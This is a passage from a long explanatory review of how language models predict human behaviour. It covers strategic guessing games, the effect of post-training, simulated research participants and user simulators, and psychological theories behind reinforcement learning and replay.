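Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see opponents as more sophisticated than people do. All five guesses are well below the students' average, but the best guess against those students was about 24, which the two GPT models nearly matched. The guesses are hard to interpret because the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills as the students. All five are too low if the model was imitating a student, but only the last three are clearly too low if it was predicting what students would do.

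Models can also err in the opposite direction. When the target was half the average, the students' guesses averaged 27, so the best guess was about 13. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 12.7, but GPT-4o guessed 20, as if the students reasoned less than they did. Llama's guess of 2 was again far too low.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to guess two-thirds of the average guess in games against either people or other AI models. In 21 of them, mostly newer ones, the typical guess was 20 against people and 0 against AI models. A guess of 20 is right if a large group averages 30. That is a reasonable expectation, because in the experiments that Alekseenko and colleagues repeated, the averages for groups of about 18 playing with the same target ranged from 19, at game theory conferences, to 37. Kim interprets the lower guesses against AI as self-awareness.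 A simpler explanation is that the training text describes computers as more logical than people.

More capable models are not clearly better at this game. When Huang and colleagues matched models against records of human players, GPT-4.1 tied for the best result, winning 17% of sessions, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. This fits the idea that stronger reasoners think too far ahead, but win rates alone don't show whether the losing guesses were too low. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found models that reasoned fewer steps ahead than people. The games therefore show that some models, but not necessarily all, expect far too much reasoning from people.

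### The effect of post-training

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested whether turning a base model into an assistant makes it a worse model of people. It compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images, using Psych-201, which records about 26 million responses by 208,000 people. Many of the researchers had earlier worked on Centaur, and they scored models the same way, by how high a probability each model gave to what each person did.

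Post-trained versions did worse in almost every comparison. The average effect size, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images. These effects are small (psychologists usually call even 0.2 small), but they were consistent across model families and sizes.

In the Qwen family, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, yet the cost of instruction training grew.

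| Generation | Loss of human-likeness from instruction training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

This trend comes from one company's models. The leading commercial assistants were not part of the test, since outsiders can't get their base models.

### Possible causes

Post-training might make models overconfident, but that can't be the only reason post-trained models predict people's choices worse than base models do. Suppose that 73% of people choose A. A base model that predicts 73% scores 0.58, where lower is better, while a post-trained model that predicts 99% scores 1.25. If overconfidence were the only difference, the two models would be equally accurate when each has to pick one answer, because both give A the higher probability. Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models were less accurate on this measure too.

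They also ruled out the prompt's format as the explanation. The main test left out the special chat layout in which assistants normally receive text, but adding it made their predictions worse. Further training doesn't always make predictions worse, since Centaur's training improved its predictions even for unfamiliar experiments.

The researchers favour the explanation that post-training replaces the goal of imitating people's language, errors included, with the goal of giving correct and helpful answers. The gap was largest for tasks on language and reasoning, as this explanation would predict, but the researchers didn't vary the training goal to test the explanation.

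Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe how such a change could happen. In RLHF, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The best result the training can reach gives each answer *x* a probability

new(*x*) ∝ old(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/τ),

where *r* is the score from the reward model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the choice rule for a person with a habit, with the base model as the habit. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that an insulted negotiator stays polite and 40% that they retaliate. If raters' approval makes the polite answer score 2 points higher, and τ is 1, the chance of retaliation falls to about 8%. The raters only wanted a polite assistant, but the model's prediction about people may change along with its manners.

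Shapira and colleagues tested for such an effect by comparing how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models did better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32. From the second round on, when players could respond to how the other side had treated them, base models did better in 82 comparisons and post-trained models in 4.

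Post-trained models also did better on games played only once, by 57 to 14, and on choices between gambles, by 62 to 28. Post-training cannot simply have erased knowledge of how people behave, because the models would then have done worse everywhere. Theory describes people fairly well in these simpler games, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to it. The advantage on gambles is harder to reconcile with the results of Binz and colleagues, who found some loss in every type of task. One possible reason is that Shapira and colleagues scored models by correlation, which does not penalize overconfidence in the same way.

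Reasoning can make a model more human-like on tasks where people reason well. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models press four buttons to find the one most likely to show red. People succeeded about 61% of the time, close to the 68% that a perfect strategy achieves. Longer reasoning brought models closer to people in how they weighed the evidence, but helped them less in choosing which button to press next.

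### Advising, teaching and negotiating

An adviser has to predict what a client will do with the advice. The savings plan with the highest expected return is a poor choice if the client sells everything after the first bad month, and a model that predicts people will maximize expected value will tend to underestimate that risk. A tutor needs to know which mistakes a student is likely to make. Binz and colleagues hope that accurate models of learners could help design lessons, but reasoning is one of the areas where post-training most reduced models' accuracy in predicting people. None of these studies measured whether advice or teaching got worse, and effects of 0.1 or 0.2 may make little difference in a single conversation.

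The evidence is most direct for negotiation. In the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, people played against language models without being told they were, a situation close to the one a negotiating assistant would face. If the assistant underestimates how often people punish a low offer, it will make too many low offers and lose deals that both sides wanted. People may also misjudge language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people expect a language model to be both rational and cooperative.

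For other purposes, it is better to act on an idealised picture of people. Someone who asks which of two loans is cheaper wants the right answer, not the one most people would give. An idealised picture also helps an assistant understand requests. If a customer picks the more expensive of two similar flights, an assistant that assumes the customer is being sensible will look for a reason, such as a shorter connection, before treating the choice as a mistake. People interpret each other this way, so they probably expect an assistant to do the same. It is also more respectful than treating every unusual choice as a bias to correct. In addition, a company with a very accurate model of its customers' weaknesses could use it to exploit them.

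Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match how people expect others to behave and another to match how people actually behave. This would suit a researcher who only wants to simulate people, but an assistant often needs both in the same conversation. To help the dieter, it should assume she means it when she says she wants lunch at the café, but also expect her to stop for a doughnut if the route passes the shop.

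## Simulated people as research participants and training partners

Researchers now run surveys and experiments on language models in place of people, and developers use language models to play the customers and users that other AI systems practise with. Both uses depend on the models' assumptions about people. As the last section described, models often assume that people are more rational than they really are, and post-training tends to make these assumptions less accurate.

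### Making a stand-in

The simplest way to simulate how dieters would respond to a new calorie label is to show a language model the label and the survey questions and tell it to answer as a participant. Running the prompt hundreds of times produces hundreds of simulated participants, who differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers can add a persona to the prompt (such as a 42-year-old nurse who is trying to lose weight), a longer life story, or the transcript of an interview with a real person. They can also fine-tune the model on people's answers in earlier studies, as was done for Centaur.

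In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real respondents to American election surveys. Its answers reproduced many of the differences between groups, including how they voted. The same year, Gati Aher and colleagues repeated classic experiments with simulated participants, including Stanley Milgram's obedience study. The simulations reproduced several of the results, but some models answered obscure factual questions far more accurately than people do. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model matched people's answers to a long-running social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their earlier answers, the model gets about 68% right.

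Fine-tuning needs far more data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their strongest fine-tuned model's predictions were 36% better aligned with people's responses in studies it was not trained on.

### Repeating published experiments

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) introduces HumanStudy-Bench, a benchmark for testing simulated participants more systematically. It contains 12 published studies on biases in judgement, economic games and social psychology, rewritten so that language models can take part. The benchmark scores 45 hypotheses, all with some support from later research with people. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, using 6,588 simulated participants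 for each version of the prompt.

One of their two scores measures whether people and models show the same effects. For each statistical test, the researchers estimate the probability that an effect exists, first from the published results (π_h) and then from the simulated ones (π_a). In the simplest case,

agreement = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a).

Suppose the published results make an effect 95% likely. The score is 0.86 if the simulated results make it 90% likely and 0.14 if they make it 10% likely. For effects that have a direction, the formula treats positive and negative effects separately, so the score is close to 0 when the published and simulated results strongly support opposite effects.

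The other score measures whether the effects are the same size:

consistency = 1 − (average squared gap between simulated and human effect sizes) / (the gap expected if the two were unrelated).

A perfect match scores 1, and effect sizes that have nothing to do with people's score about 0.

Agreement on whether effects occur ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on the model and the prompt. Consistency in effect size never exceeded 0.29. Agreement on individual tests was often very high or very low, with a quarter scoring above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. When people had shown an effect in a particular direction, the simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite effect half the time. Even when they got the direction right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

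In one of the studies, people preferred a safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and a gamble when they were described as lives lost. Simulated participants often chose the safe option under both descriptions. In another, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, by 1.71 points on average, but the typical gap among simulated participants was only 0.63 points.

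More detailed prompts did not reliably improve agreement. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15. Adding details such as age and occupation raised average agreement by 0.034. Adding a life story helped with some hypotheses and hurt with others, so average agreement barely changed.

Twelve studies are a small sample, and most of the ten models were cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so stronger models might do better. But several of the studies are famous, and their results were probably in the models' training data, which should have made the test easier.

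### Forecasting which treatments work

Other researchers have had much better results from simulated participants. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample of Americans in each experiment and compared its answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was also high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing results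 from that data.

However, the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. They were also less accurate for 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, although expert forecasters did no better on these.

These results are compatible with those of HumanStudy-Bench, partly because correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose three treatments have real effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a model predicts 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The correlation is perfect, and the model identifies the best treatment. But every prediction is twice the true size, so the consistency formula gives only 0.44.

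Overestimation can't be the whole explanation, because in HumanStudy-Bench even the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was low. The experiments also differed. In a survey experiment, people typically read something and answer questions about it, which is close to what a language model does, whereas HumanStudy-Bench includes economic games in which people decide how much to trust or share with each other. Some models' agreement on strategic tasks fell to about 0.2. A model that predicts well which message will persuade voters can therefore still predict poorly how people will bargain.

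*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to groups. It used GPT-4o to repeat three foreign-policy experiments in which nearly 4,000 people had decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader and advisers. One experiment described the outcomes of an epidemic as lives lost instead of lives saved, another varied the number of deaths in a military incident, and the third changed who had proposed an agreement.

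For individual decisions, the simulation correctly showed two effects and the absence of a third. In groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, because random guessing would get at least five directions right about 11% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues also considered statistical significance, four of the six results matched. One mismatch was in groups of equals, where more deaths made people more likely to suspect hostile intent but had no clear effect on the simulated groups.

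### Averages without the differences

A model that accurately predicts a treatment's average effect may still fail to predict who will respond to it. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic, testing, for example, whether a treatment affected older people more. The simulated and human results matched in 84% of them, but in every match neither showed a clear difference. The simulation missed all six of the clear differences found in people and produced eleven that people did not show.

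Simulated people often vary too little as well. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to survey questions varied less than real respondents' answers, and that the same prompt gave different results a few months later. In 2025 Angelina Wang and colleagues argued that models make members of a social group seem more alike than they are. They also found that a model given a demographic identity could sound more like an outsider's idea of the group than like its members. This may be because text seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns about a group partly from what outsiders have written about it.

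Too little variety could also be one reason simulated effects look too large. Researchers usually calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two groups by how much individual answers vary. If simulated answers vary 60% as much as people's, about what the last section reported for general models, the same difference between groups would look about 1.7 times as large. Running more simulated participants can make the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct this error.

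Simulation does not always reduce the variation among people. In the epidemic experiment, members of simulated groups with a leader disagreed slightly more than real members did, although in the other two experiments they agreed more than real members.

The choice of language model can determine how easily simulated people in a social network change their minds. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulated networks and found that the underlying language model mattered more than any other design choice they tested. With one model, fine-tuning on real social media data made the simulated users change their opinions nearly four times as often. The researchers had no record of real people's opinions for comparison, so they couldn't tell which rate was more realistic. Choosing a model for a simulated study of persuasion therefore means assuming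 how often people change their minds.

### When the substitute changes the conclusion

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran similar studies with people and with participants simulated by GPT-4o to compare two methods of learning from users' edits. An AI system summarised articles, and participants edited each summary to suit an audience such as children. With simulated participants, both methods did better after one article than a system that didn't learn, but then stopped improving. With people, only one method improved over ten articles, and even that result was doubtful because that method's participants seemed tired and mostly just deleted sentences.

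The simulated participants' summaries for children were also nearly twice as long as people's, at 157 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 88. Their vocabulary was less varied, though this may be partly because longer texts repeat more words. The human results are uncertain because only 30 of the 76 people recruited remained after dropouts and exclusions. But a researcher who ran only the simulation would have seen no sign of fatigue.

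Researchers can also combine simulated answers with a small number of real ones. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to do this because they consider simulated answers unreliable as replacements. A common method is

corrected effect = simulated effect for everyone + (human effect − simulated effect in the small sample).

Suppose a simulation of 1,000 people shows an effect of 0.50. For 100 of those people, the simulation predicts an effect of 0.45, but when the researcher recruits them, they show an effect of 0.20. The corrected effect for all 1,000 is 0.50 + (0.20 − 0.45) = 0.25. The correction removes the simulation's general overestimate but keeps its prediction that the other 900 people will respond slightly more than these 100.

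The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts such differences, and it predicted them poorly in the foreign-policy experiments. With a quarter of the human data, Zhu and colleagues' best version of this method had an average error of about 0.085, compared with 0.086 for the human data alone. When the human sample overrepresented some types of people, adding simulated answers made the estimates worse on average.

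These results support using simulated participants to choose which treatments to test, but not to measure their effects. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), 12 social scientists took a similar view after using a tool that rebuilds published studies for simulated participants. They saw value in trying out a study before recruiting people, but stressed that simulated results cannot replace human evidence.

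### Learning to cook with people

A simulated participant can mislead a researcher, and a simulated training partner also shapes the system that practises with it. This problem appeared in games before developers began using language models as partners. Developers built strong programs for games such as Go by having each program play against copies of itself, so it learned strategies suited to an opponent that played as it did. That is fairly safe in a competitive game, where an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the program.

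In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake lowers both players' score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice that earns 8 points if the partner then plays perfectly and 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Suppose a safer choice always earns 5. A program that models its partner as perfect takes the risky choice, but if the partner makes a mistake half the time, that choice averages only 4.5.

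Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, the cooking game described earlier. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained neural networks to imitate the players. One network served as a training partner, and another, based on different games, stood in for a person during testing. Programs that had trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with the stand-in. A program that had trained with the first network did much better with the stand-in.

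Sixty people then played with the programs. The program trained with the imitation earned significantly more overall, doing better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The programs trained with copies had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, one used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the other. People gradually learned to work around such habits, which may be why the imitation-trained program's advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in.

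An inaccurate model of people can be worse than no model. The researchers also built a program that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. When it based its predictions on an imperfect imitation of human play, the two players could get stuck in loops, and the team sometimes did much worse than with a program that assumed a perfect partner.

The imitation may have been a better training partner partly because it behaved more erratically than a trained program, and not only because it was more realistic. The system that practised with it therefore had to deal with more situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results but don't rule it out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the imitations with the original recordings and found that the imitations did not cover all the ways people had divided the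 cooking. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains with a model that generates many different partners and can learn from a small amount of human data.

### Customers who are too easy

Language models now usually play the customers that customer service assistants practise with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how realistic these user simulators are, using τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests to an airline or a shop. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models played the same customers. The assistant always ran on GPT-5.2.

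The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8%. The table compares messages from customers played by people with messages from customers played by GPT-4o.

| Type of message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
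| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted these with word lists and simple rules, so the figures are approximate. But the differences are large, and the conversations show the same pattern. A simulated customer may give a name, email address, order number and date all at once, while a person just asks for help with a return. When the assistant makes a mistake, a person is more likely to complain, while a simulated customer politely tries something else. Real customers may be even less patient than the people in the study, who were playing assigned roles and had no money at stake.

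A simulator that was both too polite and too forgetful could produce a realistic success rate by accident. The assistant also did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people themselves, and Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models had trouble following the instructions for their roles. The researchers therefore combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into a single index. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better.

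Telling a model to behave more like a real customer didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviors more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Developers also ask models to rate the service, and these ratings were too generous. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale. τ-bench's automatic check, which tests only whether the database ends up correct, was not a good substitute for people's opinions either. Of the conversations that failed this check, people considered 71% successful, often because the assistant had correctly refused a request that broke company policy or had solved the problem another way.

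### What a simulated user teaches

Training reinforces the habits that earn an assistant a high reward, and which habits do so depends partly on how users reply. Suppose that asking a clarifying question lowers the reward by 1 point because it takes time, but raises it by 5 points if the user has left out something important. If simulated users leave something out 10% of the time, asking loses half a point on average (0.1 × 5 − 1), so training removes the habit. If real users do so half the time, asking them would gain 1.5 points on average. Training with the simulated users has made the assistant behave as if people explain themselves fully, although nobody specified that assumption.

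*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had typed in real conversations with chatbots. Other language models scored the conversations, and those scores served as the reward.

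They then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and to choose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user (out of 100) | Score with the fine-tuned user (out of 100) | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 51% |
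| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the original. A developer who tested the assistant only with its training partner would have wrongly concluded that it had improved greatly. People often found this assistant's replies stiff and too full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as more personal and better at keeping track of the conversation, though some found it long-winded.

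The researchers also tried to make the role-playing more realistic, for example by giving the simulated users random traits such as impatience. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user beat the original 55% of the time, compared with 61% for the version with random traits and 68% for the fine-tuned user. Added variety seems to help, but less than data from people. Using a larger, more capable model for the role-playing user made no clear difference, while using a larger model for the fine-tuned user raised the win rate from 68% to 75%.

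WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned user, because its tasks come from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuning data. The study with people avoids this problem, but it covered only writing tasks and did not include the versions with random traits. On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where an answer's quality depends less on what the user says next.

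### Training a more difficult user

Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained a user simulator to be difficult in realistic ways (*MIMESIS*, October 2026). They started with human conversations, then added a collection in which users had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From this collection they listed 13 behaviours, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to answer a clarifying question. In the last stage of training, they rewarded the simulator for showing an assigned behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment. The list makes some of the simulator's assumptions about people explicit, so critics can dispute them. But rewarding the simulator for showing a behaviour on request doesn't ensure that it shows that behaviour as often as people do.

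Phan and colleagues trained an assistant with the finished simulator, MIMESIS, and compared it with one trained on users played by GPT-5.5. They tested both with nine other simulated users across eight kinds of task. The assistant trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1.

They raised the average to 31.1 by also using the private thoughts that the simulator writes for the user before each message. Another model turns these thoughts and the user's next message into advice on how the assistant could have replied better, and training makes replies that fit this advice more likely. The assistant therefore learns directly from the simulator's guesses about what people think, including any wrong ones.

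Phan and colleagues also report that an assistant running on GPT-5.5 succeeded at τ-bench tasks 82% to 84% of the time when leading models played the customers, compared with 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% with people, but they used the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from a better assistant rather than easier customers.

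All nine users in their main comparison were simulated, so it is still uncertain whether people would prefer the assistant trained with MIMESIS. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained with the role-playing user also gained 12 points with a simulator that was not used in its training, but people liked it no better than the original.

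## From theories of adult learning and reasoning to algorithms

Most of a simulated customer's assumptions about people come from text and recorded conversations. Designers also take ideas directly from psychology, and several well-known machine learning methods grew partly out of theories of how animals learn or how people reason. Engineers usually have to simplify a theory before a computer can run it, and they may use it for a purpose psychologists didn't intend.

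### From conditioning to temporal-difference learning

In the early 20th century Ivan Pavlov showed that a dog will salivate at a signal that regularly comes before food. Psychologists at first assumed that an animal links any two events that happen close together. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin ruled this out with experiments on rats. Once a rat has fully learned that one signal predicts an outcome, it learns little or nothing about a second signal added to the first. Psychologists call this effect blocking. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), blocking established the idea that animals learn mainly when their predictions are wrong.

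In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. After each trial, the strength *V* of every signal that was present changes by

α × (*R* − Σ*V*),

where *R* is the size of the outcome, Σ*V* is the combined prediction of all the signals present, and α is a learning rate that depends on how noticeable the signal and the outcome are. Suppose food counts for 10 and a light already predicts it perfectly. When a tone joins the light, the error is 10 − (10 + 0) = 0, so the tone's strength stays at zero.

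This rule treats a whole trial as one event and ignores the order of the signals. It therefore can't explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a tone starts responding to a light that comes before the tone, even if no food follows. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to work from moment to moment. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction *V* at each moment changes by

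α × (*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)),

where *r* is any reward that arrives before the next moment and γ discounts later rewards. The next prediction partly stands in for the outcome, so learning doesn't have to wait for the food.

Suppose a light, a tone and a click occur in that order, and food worth 10 follows the click. All predictions start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| Prediction | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 | After many trials |
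|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the light | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| At the tone | 0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| At the click | 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 10 |

On the first trial, only the click's prediction rises, because only the click comes just before food. On the second, the tone is followed by a click that already predicts 5, so the tone's prediction rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or about 2.3. The light's prediction starts to rise on the third trial.

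The new rule also predicted that if the added signal started earlier than the familiar one, the animal would learn about it after all, and the familiar signal would lose strength. Psychologists had not yet seen this effect. James Kehoe and colleagues confirmed it in rabbits in 1987.

Temporal-difference learning also had sources outside research on conditioning. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, an early paper on the theory, notes that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had described Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule before they did, as a way to train neural networks. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program adjusted its evaluation of one position towards its evaluation of a later one. The mathematics of discounted future reward came from control engineering. Psychology contributed puzzling results, such as second-order conditioning, that a good rule had to explain.

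The method then spread beyond research on animal learning. In the early 1990s, a program trained with it learned to play backgammon at master level, and *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* calls it a cornerstone of most real-world successes of reinforcement learning.

But temporal-difference learning reduces everything an animal might learn to a single number, the amount of reward to expect. Edward Tolman and others had shown that animals also learn without rewards, for example by exploring freely, and later use what they learned. The basic algorithm gains nothing from such exploration, because the rewards and predictions are all zero, so the errors are too. An animal that has often met a signal with no consequences is also slower to learn about it later. Neither Rescorla and Wagner's rule nor the basic temporal-difference rule can explain this, since the reward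 predicted from the signal stays at zero.

### The link to dopamine

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' brains behave like the error in this formula. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a signal that predicted one. These neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. In the example above, after many trials the food produces an error of 10 − 10 = 0, and leaving it out produces an error of −10.

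Later experiments tested whether these dopamine signals cause learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

Dudhabhate and Costa consider the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they list results that the standard theory cannot explain. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, and dopamine helps animals learn links between events that involve no reward. Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although a small change to the theory can account for that. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) proposes a different model because of such conflicts. The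 algorithm's success in machines doesn't depend on which theory is right, and that success is weak evidence that brains work the same way.

### Fast memory, slow learning and replay

In the 1950s a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby regions from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. Afterward, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he still remembered the more distant past. Similarly, in experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed as if the experience had never happened, while rats that lost it later did much better.

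In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores each new event quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many events have in common. If the neocortex learned a new event all at once, it would disrupt existing knowledge, because the same connections store many things. The hippocampus therefore reactivates new memories repeatedly, mixed in with others, and the neocortex changes a little each time.

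Experience replay is a similar method in machine learning. A program stores the situation, action, reward and next situation from each experience, then trains on these records many times. In the conditioning example, the light gained no value until the third trial. A program that stored the first trial and replayed it backwards, starting with the click, would raise the value of the click to 5, the tone to 2.3 and the light to 1.0 in a single pass.

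Lin (1992) described this method in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, three years before the theory of 1995, so the theory can't have caused its invention. Lin's reason was practical. Using an experience once and then discarding it is wasteful, particularly if the experience was rare or involved damage to the machine. Lin also warned against replaying too much. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, a program that keeps replaying one occasion when it avoided the penalty will come to treat the action as harmless.

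The theory may have influenced the method's later use. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind combined replay with a large neural network to play Atari video games. Its first paper on the work credited Lin and gave engineering reasons for using replay. A 2015 version in *Nature* called replay biologically inspired and also cited the 1995 theory. DeepMind's Dharshan Kumaran later told Research & Development World that the theory had inspired parts of the network. He was presenting a review of the theory that he had written with James McClelland, one of its originators, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The review (Kumaran et al., 2016) notes that the theory drew on earlier ideas by David Marr, so brain research could have reached engineers by other routes. This evidence suggests that the theory gave engineers a reason to value a method they already had.

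The algorithm also leaves out much of what the hippocampus does. A basic replay program repeats stored experiences exactly, often picking them at random. Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, point out that replay in the brain can construct sequences the animal never experienced. A person can also act on something that happened once, but a basic program uses its stored records only to train the slow network. Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, therefore add a second, fast-learning system that keeps separate records of individual situations.

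### Reading goals from actions

Inverse planning is a theory of how people work out each other's goals. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that an observer imagines how someone would act with each possible goal, then asks which goal best explains what the person did:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The first factor on the right comes from a planning program that usually, but not always, picks the best action. Suppose someone at a junction is heading for either a café or a library. Turning left is two minutes quicker than turning right for the café and two minutes slower for the library. Under the choice rule with a β of 1 per minute, someone going to the café turns left 88% of the time, and someone going to the library does so 12% of the time. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, one left turn makes the café 88% likely, and a second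 such turn raises this to 98%.

Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving through simple mazes and asked them to rate the possible goals. Their model's ratings closely matched people's. A later version also inferred beliefs. In one scene, a student walks past a food truck to look behind a building, finds a different truck there, and goes back to the first. Observers conclude that the student had hoped to find a third truck behind the building.

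The mathematics is nearly the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, which computer scientists had named in the late 1990s, and the planning model came from engineering, so ideas moved in both directions. Psychologists added tests against human judgement and a richer picture of the person observed, including their mistaken beliefs. The program that Evans and colleagues used to infer whether someone preferred doughnuts belongs to this tradition. In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a program that can make sense of failure because it assumes people plan only a little way ahead and then plan again. If someone uses their only key on the wrong door, it can infer that they made a mistake, while a program that assumes perfect planning has to infer that they wanted whatever was behind that door.

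Psychologists count the model as right if it agrees with human observers, even when the observers are wrong about the person they are watching, but a machine assistant needs to know the person's actual goal. Liu and colleagues' study of choices between sweets found that people interpret each other as more rational than they really are, so a machine that copies human observers will probably copy this error. Most programs also need a list of possible goals and a map of the surroundings, both of which the psychologists supplied in their experiments.

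### Biases as a good use of limited thinking

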